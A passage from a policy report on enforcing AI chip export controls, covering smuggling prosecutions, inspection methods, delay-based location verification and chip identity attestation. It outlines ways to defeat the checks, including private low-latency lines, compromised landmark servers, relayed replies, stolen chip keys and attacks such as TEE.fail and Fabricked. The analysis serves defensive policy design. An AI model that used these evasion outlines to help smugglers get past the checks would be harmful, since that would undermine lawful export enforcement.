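The largest prosecution involves Supermicro. In 2026 the Justice Department charged three men connected with the company, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a front company and that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the group allegedly fooled inspectors by filling the site with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

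Delay-based location verification would probably have exposed the scheme. A replica has no secret key to sign a reply with, and the real chips, once in China, would have either not replied or replied too slowly. Grunewald and Fist suggest requiring a first check within a month of shipment. On that schedule, officials would have learned of the first missing servers too late to recover them, but early enough to stop many later sales.

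Cheaper tools could have worked too. An inspector who switched on a few randomly chosen servers would have found the replicas at once. Prosecutors also say the front company couldn't have stored or used everything it bought. A supplier could have discovered this by asking about the front company's data centre before the sale. But prosecutors allege that the supplier's employees took part in the scheme, so someone outside the supplier would have had to ask.

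Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have announced no charges against it. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, and visited the company with Singaporean authorities in June. The Justice Department then took over and is running a criminal investigation.

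Location checks could have shown which of the 50,000 missing processors were running outside China, but Huang testified that customers often left computers in boxes for weeks or months before setting them up, and a boxed chip can't respond to a check. The checks would therefore have needed a deadline after which failure to respond counted as a violation. Until then, inspectors with the right to open the boxes would have learned more than the checks revealed.

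Better detection might not have changed much at Megaspeed, because officials were slow to act on what they already suspected. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says his department pressed for months to put the company on a trade blacklist, according to El País' *EE.UU. abre una causa penal contra Megaspeed por la venta ilegal*. The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after Nvidia's own ban. Nvidia argues that it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

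A mandate might have missed the best-established smuggling case. In October 2025 the Houston businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. Prosecutors separately allege that others in the network used straw buyers, some of whom said the chips were for American customers. According to the charges, as reported in Real America's Voice's *DOJ announces arrests, charges against two Chinese men over alleged smuggling*, workers then relabelled the chips in US warehouses with the name of a fake company.

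A rule for declared exports wouldn't have covered chips that officially stayed in the United States. To cover them, Nvidia would have had to build the mechanism into every chip, and American owners would have had to comply with the checks too. Banks and customs officers were better placed to notice this network, because Hsu's operation received more than $50 million in transfers from China and the shipping papers allegedly described the chips as generic computer parts.

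The October 2026 indictment of Greg Lui, owner of Earthmade Computer, is the case best suited to location checks. Prosecutors allege that Lui conspired to smuggle more than $300 million of servers using false documents about the end users. According to Outlook India, one shipment of 27 servers went to Kuala Lumpur and then to a buyer in China. The named user in such a scheme could not have produced a fast reply from Malaysia, so a location check would have flagged the servers soon after their installation date. Visiting that user might have exposed the fraud more cheaply, but someone would first have had to pick that user out from the honest ones.

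These four cases probably understate what tracking would add, because existing methods caught all of them. Epoch AI's central assumption is that 75 of every 100 diverted chips have never been detected. A mechanism that flagged 80% of those would reveal another 60. The gain would be smaller if smugglers switched to straw buyers in the United States, or if officials took as long to act as they did with Megaspeed.

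### Inspections, returns and customer checks

Avellar and Grunewald compare ten ways to verify compliance that governments could introduce within about a year. The table lists the seven most relevant to diversion.

| Method | Already in use? | Effectiveness rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing chips through shipping documents | Partly | Low | Smugglers can forge documents |
| On-site inspections | Yes | High | Expensive, and operators can stage them |
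| Remote video inspections with fixed cameras | Partly | Medium | AI can generate a false video feed |
| Video tours directed by an auditor | Partly | Medium | Operators control what the camera can reach |
| Random requests to return a chip | No | High | Needs a registry and trained staff to receive chips |
| Delay-based location verification | No | High | Works only once the chip is installed and connected |
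| Stricter customer checks before sale | Yes | Medium | Cannot follow the chip after the sale |

Avellar and Grunewald say these ratings reflect their own judgement "rather than empirical testing". They also assessed costs qualitatively. They considered three kinds of adversary: state-linked buyers, commercial buyers hiding behind shell companies, and brokers who specialise in forbidden sales. "High" means a method is hard for any of them to evade. "Medium" means a sophisticated actor could evade it, and "low" means someone with moderate resources could do so alone.

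The high ratings are therefore informed opinions about well-run versions of each method, not detection rates. The paper gives on-site inspections a high rating even though it describes the dummy servers. It also rates delay-based verification highly, while explaining how attackers could use unusually fast connections to disguise a chip's location or take over a landmark server. Grunewald also co-wrote the CNAS paper, which recommended location verification, and Epoch AI built on that paper's model. Because the leading estimates and the leading comparison of remedies share some people and assumptions, a test by outsiders would be especially useful.

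The strongest argument for automated checks is that they can be repeated often. Grunewald and Fist describe a broker handling a $120 million order of H100s who rented space in a Malaysian data centre to fool any visiting Nvidia inspectors. The chips stayed there for some weeks, then went to China. A single visit or a single location check on arrival would have missed the move, but a monthly check would have caught it, and software can run one at little extra cost. BIS doesn't have the staff to inspect sites that often. As of 2025, it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to Grunewald and Fist.

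Random return requests are the most interesting alternative because they require no change to the chip. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, BIS would pick serial numbers from a registry and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office. Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden would be small, since data centres already replace faulty chips. Operators of one American fleet of 1,056 processors replaced about 0.45% of them a year.

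That fleet consisted of A100s and H100s, though, and removing a single chip is probably more disruptive in newer systems, which pack dozens into one liquid-cooled rack. A smuggler could also sometimes meet the deadline by flying a requested chip back, since Shenzhen is about four hours by air from Singapore. This is easy for one chip, but repeated requests make it expensive and risky.

Customer checks can work before a chip leaves, which is an advantage, but they are weak against new shell companies. Smugglers can set one up online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while exposing it can take years. Exporters could still ask harder questions of a new company placing a very large order, such as where its data centre is and who is paying. Independent auditors could check that exporters had asked these questions.

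The fairest comparison for chip tracking is a properly staffed program of surprise inspections, random returns and audited customer checks, rather than today's paperwork. If that program finds nearly as many diverted chips in a trial as tracking does, the case for changing the chips is much weaker. If governments can't afford the staff and travel to run it across thousands of sites, tracking may be the only realistic way to check most chips regularly.

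### What no location check can see

A chip in a crate can't respond to a landmark server, so a location system can't detect diversion between the factory and the data centre until the chip misses its first check. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 30 servers that were falsely described on their papers, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). They had seized 72 others in June. A location system would eventually have shown that such servers never came online, if they were on its list, but the customs officers stopped them before they reached the buyer.

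A mandate would also do little about the hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips that may have reached China by the end of 2025. Nvidia could send a location feature to older chips as a software update, but someone who bought a smuggled chip has good reason not to install it.

The largest blind spot is remote rental, because the rented chips never move. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, used Nvidia chips there to build AI models, and planned to take the models home. Most customers can log in from China without travelling. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes rentals, so it doesn't cover all the American computing power available to Chinese companies.

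Finding prohibited rentals requires information about customers. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors use cloud companies' billing and usage records to work out how much computing power each customer receives. Providers would also have to share information, because a customer could split its work among several of them. MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on overseas data centres applies when suppliers know that Chinese customers will get more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals roughly 750 H100s by the department's measure of chip performance. The rule depends on what suppliers know about their customers' customers, which is the same weakness smugglers have exploited.

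The option to rent chips also reduces the benefit of a location mandate. If smuggling becomes harder, some Chinese buyers will rent instead, so China will lose less computing power than the blocked chips would have provided. Buyers who need secrecy, such as military laboratories, are less likely to switch, because the operator of a foreign data centre could monitor their work or cut it off. Unless the government also controls rentals, location checks would therefore probably do more to keep chips from the Chinese military than to limit the computing power available to Chinese AI companies.

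## Testing whether signal delay can locate a chip

Location checks can keep chips out of a Chinese military laboratory only if a timed reply shows that a chip is somewhere else. The physics behind the method is simple and sound, but its usefulness at a particular data centre depends on how far the site is from China and how quickly a chip that is actually there can reply.

### From a timed reply to a distance

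IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed a basic design. A later outline with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, adds practical detail. A check would go roughly as follows:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The computer that houses the chip passes the number on. The chip signs it with its secret key, and the computer sends the signed number back.
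3. When the reply arrives, the landmark server stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to the right chip.
4. The server repeats the exchange, typically about 20 times, and keeps the fastest result.
5. It converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
6. Other landmark servers do the same, and the operator of the system combines the results.
7. The operator repeats the check over hours or days before treating a chip as suspicious.

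The number is random so that the owner can't prepare a signed answer in advance. The fastest reply is the most informative because congestion can make a chip look farther away but never nearer. The landmark server times the replies, so the test doesn't rely on a clock in the owner's building. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version in which the chip starts the exchange, works out its own position and reports only that it is in an allowed area. This version is more private, but it relies on a clock in the owner's possession.

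As a formula, the bound is:

distance ≤ ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

The earlier figure of 150 kilometres for each millisecond of delay assumes the speed of light in a vacuum, which no signal can exceed. Light in ordinary optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, compared with 300 in a vacuum, which would cut the allowance to 100 kilometres. This bound is tighter, but it assumes the signal travels the whole route through fibre.

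Each timed reply shows that the chip must be somewhere inside a circle around a landmark server. With several servers, the chip must be where all the circles overlap. If two servers are 800 kilometres apart and each circle has a radius of 500 kilometres, the overlap is a lens 200 kilometres wide and 600 kilometres long.

If the circles are calculated from the speed of light in a vacuum and the servers are honest, the chip's true position is inside every circle, however bad the network is. The circles for a chip in China can therefore never exclude China. Errors occur only when a chip outside China replies too slowly for its circles to exclude China.

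### Why Singapore is easy and Hanoi is hard

Singapore is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, leaving aside disputed reefs in the South China Sea. If a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply within 13 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,950 kilometres away and can't be in China. A chip in Singapore can easily reply in that time. If it is 30 kilometres from the server and the cable is twice as long as the direct distance, the signal spends 0.6 milliseconds in the cable, which leaves more than 12 milliseconds for the chip to sign the number and for network delays.

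Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the nearest point on the Chinese border, so the reply has to arrive within about 0.9 milliseconds. The same 60-kilometre cable takes up two-thirds of that time, leaving 0.3 milliseconds for everything else.

Signing alone could take longer. The cloud company io.net says in its *confidential compute attestation guide* that full attestation of an Nvidia chip normally takes 30 to 60 seconds. Most of that is probably software steps and downloads, which a location check wouldn't time, but the chip would still have to sign something during the timed part. If signing took 5 milliseconds, the circle's radius would grow by 750 kilometres. The check could still work in Singapore with that much added error, but not in Hanoi.

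The operator could subtract a standard signing time from the measurement. This is safe only if no chip can sign faster than the standard, because a faster chip would look closer than it was. Another option is a "distance-bounding" protocol, which times a very simple exchange and leaves the slow signature until afterwards, but the chip's firmware would have to support it. Nvidia could settle how much signing time matters by publishing the fastest and slowest times for each model, which would be among the easiest evidence for a government to obtain.

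Another problem is that cables rarely run straight. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 kilometres to cover a direct distance of about 7,500. Detours can be much worse over short distances, since internet providers in some countries send domestic traffic abroad and back. If a provider in Hanoi routed its traffic through Hong Kong, a reply would take at least 17 milliseconds even if the chip and the landmark server were on the same street.

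Moving the server to a better position can remove the detour but can't add margin. The margin is the server's distance from China minus its distance from the chip, and by the triangle inequality it can never exceed the chip's own distance from China. For a chip in Hanoi, the margin is at most 140 kilometres, which a server beside the chip already achieves.

Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and one of the Act's sponsors, takes this idea further in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* by describing a trusted electronic module near the chips. The module would query each chip and require a signed reply in under 10 microseconds, which would put the chip within 1.5 kilometres of the module. This would solve Hanoi's problem if chips could reply that fast, but officials would need seals and inspections to know that nobody had moved the module.

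Officials could also relax the limit. The nearest large Chinese city to Hanoi is Nanning, more than 300 kilometres away, so a limit of 2 milliseconds would exclude it. They would be assuming that nobody would build a data centre in the hills along the border. That may be reasonable, but officials should state the assumption in any rule that relies on it.

Many of the known smuggling routes run through Singapore and Malaysia, where the method still works if replies are considerably delayed. A single worldwide accuracy figure doesn't show how this tolerance varies by destination. Officials should ask how fast a reply must be for each destination, and how often chips that are actually there reply that fast.

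### Whether a cheat can shorten the delay

Published accounts disagree about whether attackers can reduce signal delay as well as add to it. The Heritage Foundation commentary *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that they can only add delay. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) makes a similar point. But IAPS warns that attackers can also reduce delay by using private high-speed lines, and Avellar and Grunewald repeat the warning.

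Splitting the delay into two parts resolves the disagreement. One part is the time light would need to cover the distance in a straight line through a vacuum, which nobody can reduce. The rest comes from slower travel through glass, indirect cables, queues and processing, and an attacker with money can reduce much of it. Whether the shorter delay helps the attacker depends on how the operator converts delay into distance.

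| How the operator converts delay into distance | Reply needed in Singapore | Reply needed in Hanoi | What an owner in China would need to beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum speed | 13 ms | 0.9 ms | Control of a landmark server or the chip's secret key |
| Fibre speed | Just under 20 ms | 1.4 ms | A connection faster than ordinary fibre for much of the route |
| Calibration to typical traffic | Varies | Varies | A private line that is better than the ordinary internet |

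IAPS illustrates its proposal with a chip in Tokyo and a landmark server in Osaka. The one-way time is 4.665 milliseconds, which at fibre speed puts the chip within 933 kilometres of Osaka. IAPS concludes that the chip is very unlikely to be in China. But China's north-eastern corner is only about 960 kilometres from Osaka, less than 30 kilometres outside that radius. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the radius is 1,400 kilometres, so the chip could be in China. A landmark server in Tokyo would remove the doubt. A chip in Shanghai, with a one-way time of 24.24 milliseconds, would fail the check at either speed.

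Calibration is the easiest rule to beat. The later outline recommends it, following a method by Sheng and colleagues that uses measurements between landmark servers to fit a curve relating distance to delay. About 95% of the server pairs are no farther apart than the curve predicts for their delay. This suits honest users on ordinary networks, but about one pair in 20 is farther apart than predicted even when nobody is cheating. An attacker would pay for a connection that put its chips in that group.

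The price of a private fibre line probably wouldn't stop a large smuggler. IAPS estimates that leasing one costs roughly $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. A line as long as the distance from Hanoi to the border would cost about $9,000 to $130,000 a month, or at most about $13 a month per chip for 10,000 chips. The risk of exposure may deter smugglers more, because a telecom company has to supply the line and its records could reveal the arrangement.

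Adding delay is much easier, since an owner needs to control only its own network. IAPS cites experiments by Gill and colleagues in which added delay moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Those attacks worked against systems that estimate a computer's most probable location, but they don't work against a rule that requires a fast reply, because a slower reply only enlarges the circle within which the chip could be.

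A smuggler can still blame a long signal delay on a slow connection. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) suggests that if the delay is so long that the chip could be anywhere in an enormous circle, that would itself be a warning sign. This is true in Singapore, where chips that are actually there should reply quickly, but much less so in a country where half the data centres have slow connections, because smuggled chips would not stand out.

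The vacuum-speed rule resists cheating best but is the hardest for honest owners to satisfy. After informal experiments with real network timings, IAPS thought the rule might fail to confirm nearby machines more than half the time. If the operator treated each failure as an alarm, honest chips would give the agency more false leads than it could investigate. Governments could therefore use the vacuum speed where geography allows and put landmark servers much closer to the chips elsewhere. Where they use a looser rule, they should count it as weaker evidence against well-funded smugglers.

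### What the tests have measured

Most of the public evidence consists of demonstrations that the parts can work together. Validation requires measuring how often the system gives the wrong answer in realistic conditions, including when someone is trying to defeat it.

The H100 prototypes are the usual example. Transformer reports that one test used Google's Cloud Run service for its landmark servers, which suggests that a government could rent much of the network. Avellar and Grunewald call the H100 prototype "rudimentary". CAIS Action Fund refers to "working prototypes" and says the method can place a chip within about 50 miles, or 80 kilometres, but doesn't connect that figure to any H100 test. None of the three sources states who ran the tests, how many chips were involved, how large the errors were or whether anyone tried to cheat. The prototypes therefore offer almost no evidence about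 detection rates or false alarms.

In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated its own software for estimating a chip's position from delays to Nvidia's servers. The report gives no accuracy figure. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* adds that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software collects network delay along with other readings and has the chip sign them. If the customer's software, rather than Nvidia's servers, measures the delay, the signature shows only that the chip signed the number, which could still be false.

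Alpay and Alpay have published the most detailed measurements on AI chips. In June 2026 they rented machines from cloud providers and timed the connections to them from computers at known places around the world. The results varied widely:

- For a Blackwell B200, 169 landmarks replied, and the timings placed the machine within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre.
- For an older V100, 167 landmarks placed the machine within 270 kilometres of its declared site.
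- For a machine in Sofia, only 30 of 48 landmarks gave a usable time, and the tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres.

The distance to the nearest landmark explains much of the difference. The round-trip time between the B200 and its nearest landmark was 0.79 milliseconds, which at fibre speed puts the chip within 79 kilometres of that landmark. Only this test comes close to CAIS Action Fund's figure of 50 miles (80 kilometres). For the V100, the nearest useful landmark gave a radius of 298 kilometres. A circle of that size around Singapore would exclude China, but one around Hanoi would include part of it.

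Alpay and Alpay also checked whether the timings could rule out 11 false locations. The timings ruled out all 11 for the B200 and the V100, but only nine for the machine in Sofia, with Reykjavik among the two that remained. Some of the false locations in the Sofia test, including Sydney, Buenos Aires and Tokyo, were easy to rule out because they are so far from Bulgaria. A test relevant to smuggling would need to show whether the system can distinguish closer cities, such as Hanoi in Vietnam and Nanning in China.

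These tests have three other limits as evidence for a mandate. First, nobody tried to cheat. Second, the "true" location was the one the provider had claimed, so a convincing lie could have spoiled the comparison. Third, the landmarks timed the host computer's network connection, not a reply signed by the AI chip. Alpay and Alpay identify the chip separately, from tiny differences in how quickly its parts reach memory, and then bind both results into one certificate. The certificate prevents anyone from altering the results later, but it doesn't prove that the chip was in the same building as the computer that answered.

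Results for ordinary computers have been more encouraging. According to the later outline, Kohls and Diaz located computers in Europe to within about 100 kilometres using 80 landmarks, and Sheng and colleagues had similar results in the United States using 450. But both regions have dense, well-run networks, and few smuggled chips pass through them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists accuracy in and around countries under export controls as an open question, along with the rate of false alarms and the difficulty of checking millions of chips.

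The closest thing to a validation is a planned 18-month project described in Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. It will use two servers of eight H100s each at a government-funded research institute, and one goal is to detect an unauthorised move of the chips. The institute will design the attacks without showing Lucid the plan, which is valuable because Lucid develops location verification itself. The partners will publish the results even if the system fails.

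Sixteen chips are enough to find a serious flaw but far too few to measure the false-alarm rate. Even if none of the 16 raised a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. Lucid's design also ties each server's identity to hardware and uses audits to check the server's location, so a successful test wouldn't necessarily validate the timing method.

### How the check can fail

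Some data centres keep their machines off the internet, a practice called air-gapping, and many more have firewalls that block incoming messages from unknown senders. A firewall is easy to adjust if the owner agrees, but an air-gapped site needs another method, such as an audit. Exporters could measure the problem without laboratory tests by surveying their customers and reporting what share of chips sit in buildings that will never accept a landmark's message. If the share is 3%, auditors can handle it, but if it is 40%, timed replies can't be the main way to enforce the rule.

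**Congested networks.** Repeating the exchange works well when congestion is temporary. If only one exchange in five is fast enough, and the exchanges are independent, the chance that all 20 are too slow is about 1%. But congestion at a busy hour slows every exchange made in that hour, and a route through another country is slow all day. The later outline therefore recommends comparing results over several days and connecting landmark servers directly to the customers' internet providers. To find out whether this is enough, testers would have to run checks for months in real data centres in Malaysia, Vietnam and the Gulf, and count the chips that are in their declared location but never respond within the time limit.

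If one fast reply is enough to clear a chip, anyone who controls one landmark server can falsely clear every chip that reports to it. Gaining control takes a successful break-in or physical access to the building, so a server in a hostile country is a poor choice. IAPS cites work by Jiang and colleagues in which controlling a third of the landmarks shifted a computer's estimated position by about 700 kilometres.

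Honest mistakes can do the same damage. One of the 169 landmarks in the B200 test reported a reply in less than a millisecond, which was physically impossible given how far away its registered location was. The landmark was almost certainly somewhere else. Alpay and Alpay noticed because its result conflicted with those from the other 168 landmarks, but a system with one server per city would have had nothing to compare it with.

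Operators can require two or three independently run servers to agree before clearing a chip. This makes the system safer but harder for honest owners, because every data centre then needs several servers nearby. A red team with control of one server should try to clear a chip that is in the wrong country. Attackers may also flood the servers with traffic to take them offline. According to the later outline, most such attacks last only hours, so a check that runs over several days should still work.

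**Relayed replies.** An owner could put a computer near the landmark server and have it forward each challenge to a chip in China. This needs little more than a rented machine, but if the real chip has to sign the number, relaying only adds to the delay, as with the proxies discussed earlier. The method works if the owner has stolen the chip's secret key, because the nearby computer can then sign the number itself. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that physical access to a chip can make such theft possible.

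It also succeeds if the landmark server times the wrong machine. AI chips generally can't run the exchange alone, so an ordinary processor in the same server does it for them. The later outline requires this processor to only pass on signed messages, never produce them. Testers can check this by putting the AI chip and the processor that handles its exchange in different cities. If the measured distance doesn't grow, the system is locating the processor.

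### What a missing reply means

A smuggler can more simply leave the chip disconnected from the landmark servers than attempt any of these attacks. Doing so is free, needs no expertise and works against every version of the protocol. Most chips in China will therefore probably never respond to a location check, and the value of the whole system depends on what officials do about chips that don't respond.

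Some chips that were never diverted will also fail to respond, because they are in crates, broken, in storage or behind a misconfigured firewall. In the earlier illustration, 20,000 of a million chips abroad were diverted. If none of those respond and 5% of the other chips also fail to, officials have a list of 69,000 unresponsive chips, of which 29% are diverted. Reminders and telephone calls would improve this evidence more than a better clock would. If they cut the 5% to 0.5%, the list shrinks to 24,900 chips, of which 80% are diverted.

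These percentages are invented, and how often honest owners' chips miss checks is probably the method's most important unknown. Testers could measure this by tracking chips at trusted customers and recording every missed check, its cause and how long the owner took to fix it. The results would also show how long officials should wait before they act. If they act after a week, they may mostly flag chips that are still in crates or blocked by firewalls, but waiting a year would give a shell company time to disappear.

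Officials can also learn from how many of a customer's chips fail to reply. One silent chip in a thousand is probably broken, but a customer whose entire shipment has never replied needs a visit, even though the reason may be innocent, since one firewall setting can silence a whole building. Owners could also report smuggled chips as broken. In the American fleet described earlier, operators replaced about 0.45% of processors a year, so a buyer who reported a tenth of its chips dead would stand out. The later outline would require owners to report when they resell or retire a chip, and officials could ask to see the chips reported dead.

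If a chip replies slowly or not at all, BIS should therefore ask questions and then inspect it, rather than go straight to a penalty. A quick reply can establish with confidence that the chip was outside China at that moment. The method is mainly useful for ruling out chips that are where they should be, so that BIS's few inspectors can concentrate on the rest.

Some designs would give smugglers a reason to answer location checks. The later outline suggests that a chip could slow down or stop working after failed checks, but only once thorough testing has shown the system to be accurate and secure. This caution is justified because a false alarm could slow or disable an honest customer's chip. According to CAIS Action Fund, the Act doesn't require such a feature.

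## Testing chip identity and tamper-evident features

A quick reply to a location check is evidence of a chip's location only if that chip sent it. Remote checks identify the sender by a secret key inside the chip, so their reliability depends on how hard the key is to copy.

### How a chip proves its identity

Nvidia publishes few details of its security design. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) inferred how the H100 works, partly by intercepting messages between the chip and Nvidia's software. During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each chip, where only one small security processor can read it. The chip combines this key with measurements of its own firmware to produce an attestation key, which it uses to sign reports about its identity and state.

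A chain of five certificates links the signature to Nvidia. The first certifies the attestation key, the second certifies the individual chip, and the other three end with a root certificate. The verifier keeps its own copy of the root certificate. It also checks an Nvidia server for revoked certificates and compares the firmware measurements with approved values.

If every step succeeds, the verifier knows that a genuine Nvidia chip signed the report. A location check also has to establish that this is the specific chip that was exported to the customer. Someone must keep a registry that links each chip's certificate to a sale, and the landmark server must check it. Otherwise, a customer could use one H100 in Kuala Lumpur to pass the location checks for any number of H100s in Shenzhen.

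If someone copies a chip's key, the certificates stay valid and every step of the identity check still succeeds. Officials would notice if both the real chip and a device using the copied key responded, but the smuggler can keep the real chip offline.

How well Nvidia could recover from a theft depends on which key leaked. The attestation key depends on the firmware, so a firmware update should replace it, but nobody can replace the fused key. If a flaw exposed the fused keys of a whole model, Nvidia could either revoke them all, which would leave honest owners unable to pass the check, or keep accepting replies that anyone might have forged.

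### What attackers have broken so far

The attacks described here broke protections in the ordinary Intel and AMD processors that sit beside AI chips in a server. None of them extracted the fused key from an Nvidia chip. But Nvidia's confidential computing, which hides a customer's work from the server's operator, depends on similar protections in the Intel and AMD processors.

The best-known attack is TEE.fail, named after the "trusted execution environments" it breaks. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe placing a small circuit board between a server's memory module and its slot and recording the encrypted traffic. Intel's encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, so they could match patterns in the traffic and work out a secret key. With it they forged attestation reports that appeared to come from a fully updated Intel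 machine. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own.

The attack required physical access, control of the operating system and less than $1,000 of equipment, including tweezers, a soldering iron and a second-hand analyser. Earlier work had put the equipment cost at about $170,000. Estimates of the time needed range from three minutes, in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), to about 15 minutes, in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. The review also covers WireTap, a related attack on older Intel machines.

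A third attack, "Fabricked", needs no physical access. Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed it in April 2026. Malicious motherboard firmware skips a step that should lock down how an AMD processor routes memory traffic. The attacker can then forge attestation reports, and the method worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

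| Attack | Disclosed | What it forged | Access needed | Cost and time | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel attestation | Physical | Under $1,000, under 45 minutes | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel attestation | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000, 3 to 15 minutes | Out of scope |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | AMD attestation | Control of the server's firmware | Software only | Firmware updates |

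The vendors' responses depended on whether the attack required physical access to the machine. AMD fixed Fabricked, which did not, but said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no defence against TEE.fail because its product does not cover physical attacks. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has also indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update. Similarly, Tee and Happel cite Nvidia's documentation to show that the company did not design its confidential computing to resist advanced physical attacks.

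This is a defensible policy for cloud computing, where armed guards and biometric locks keep attackers away from the servers. It doesn't suit chip tracking, because the suspect owns the building where the chips are kept. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a processor is in a secure data centre before trusting its attestation. A location check would reverse that order by relying on the attestation to establish where the processor is.

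Intel has proposed letting data centre operators sign a statement that a particular machine is in their custody. The Ritual engineer considers this the most important near-term remedy, although the tools have not shipped. The statement's value as evidence depends on who signs it. Google's signature would be good evidence of where a machine is, but a shell company in Malaysia could sign the same statement.

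If a location check relies on the server's main processor to authenticate the AI chip, a smuggler could defeat it with a method like TEE.fail. If the AI chip signs the landmark server's random number, the smuggler has to steal the chip's own key. The signature must cover the number that the landmark server is timing, because attestations are easy to relay. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an internet connection, and none stopped an attacker from relaying it, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*.

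The most important unknown is therefore the cost of stealing an Nvidia chip's own key. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip's package, and they consider such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Tee and Happel are more concerned, noting that researchers have used focused ion beams and laser microscopes to extract secrets from other chips. Neither paper estimates the cost of extracting the key from an H100.

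### Recognising a chip by its physical quirks

Tee and Happel propose identifying chips without a key. No two chips leave the factory exactly alike, and software can measure some of the differences. In their method, many parts of the chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it forms a fingerprint. A random number called a seed determines which parts compete and how long each one waits. Each seed produces a different fingerprint, so an owner can't record one fingerprint and replay it for another seed. Each chip's fingerprints would be recorded before sale, and a trusted server would later request one of them.

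The test used 24 rented H200s, with two seeds and ten runs for each chip and seed, or 480 runs in all. Eight of every ten runs served as the record, and the other two were checked against it. A single run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

This shows that chips of the same model differ measurably and that software alone can tell a small group of them apart. The result is promising for a first attempt, but every trial reused the same 24 chips, which form 276 pairs. Even if no pair looked alike, roughly 1% of pairs in the wider population still could, assuming each pair counts as independent evidence. In a shipment of 1,000, each chip might then have about ten lookalikes, any of which could pass an identity check in its place.

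Other fingerprinting studies don't fill the gap. Alpay and Alpay reported 100% accuracy with a different method, but they were distinguishing two different products and acknowledge that this doesn't show that chips of the same model can be told apart. Their fingerprint did stay stable during six hours at full load. The largest test comes from web tracking. Laor and colleagues' *DRAWNAPART* (2022) introduced a technique that uses graphics chips to recognise website visitors' devices. Bitdefender's *Researchers Discover How to Use GPU-Based Fingerprinting for User Tracking* reports that, across 2,550 devices, the technique extended the typical tracking time from 17.5 to 28 days. Enforcing an export rule requires recognising a chip for years. Tee and Happel's method may well do better, because their software has much more access to the hardware than a web page does.

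Nobody has shown that the H200 fingerprints survive shipping, heat and ageing, or that they resist forgery. An attacker who could predict a chip's responses could forge its fingerprint without having the chip, and researchers have used machine learning to predict the responses of several earlier devices that relied on manufacturing differences. Tee and Happel say that establishing security would probably take several rounds of red-teaming. They also suggest developing many fingerprinting functions, so that an attacker who had broken the known ones could still face a new one.

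A more immediate problem is that each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while a chip in Singapore has to reply within 13 milliseconds to rule out China, assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. Officials could add 2.9 seconds to the limit, but an owner who made the function run 1% faster, perhaps by raising the chip's clock speed, would gain 29 milliseconds. In that time a signal can travel 2,900 kilometres through fibre and back, which is farther than from Singapore to Hainan. For now, fingerprints are therefore better suited to inspections, where the delay does not matter. An inspector beside the server, or an embassy that has received a returned chip, could run the function to check whether someone had moved a stolen key or a serial-number sticker to a different chip.

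### Seals, enclosures and FlexHEG

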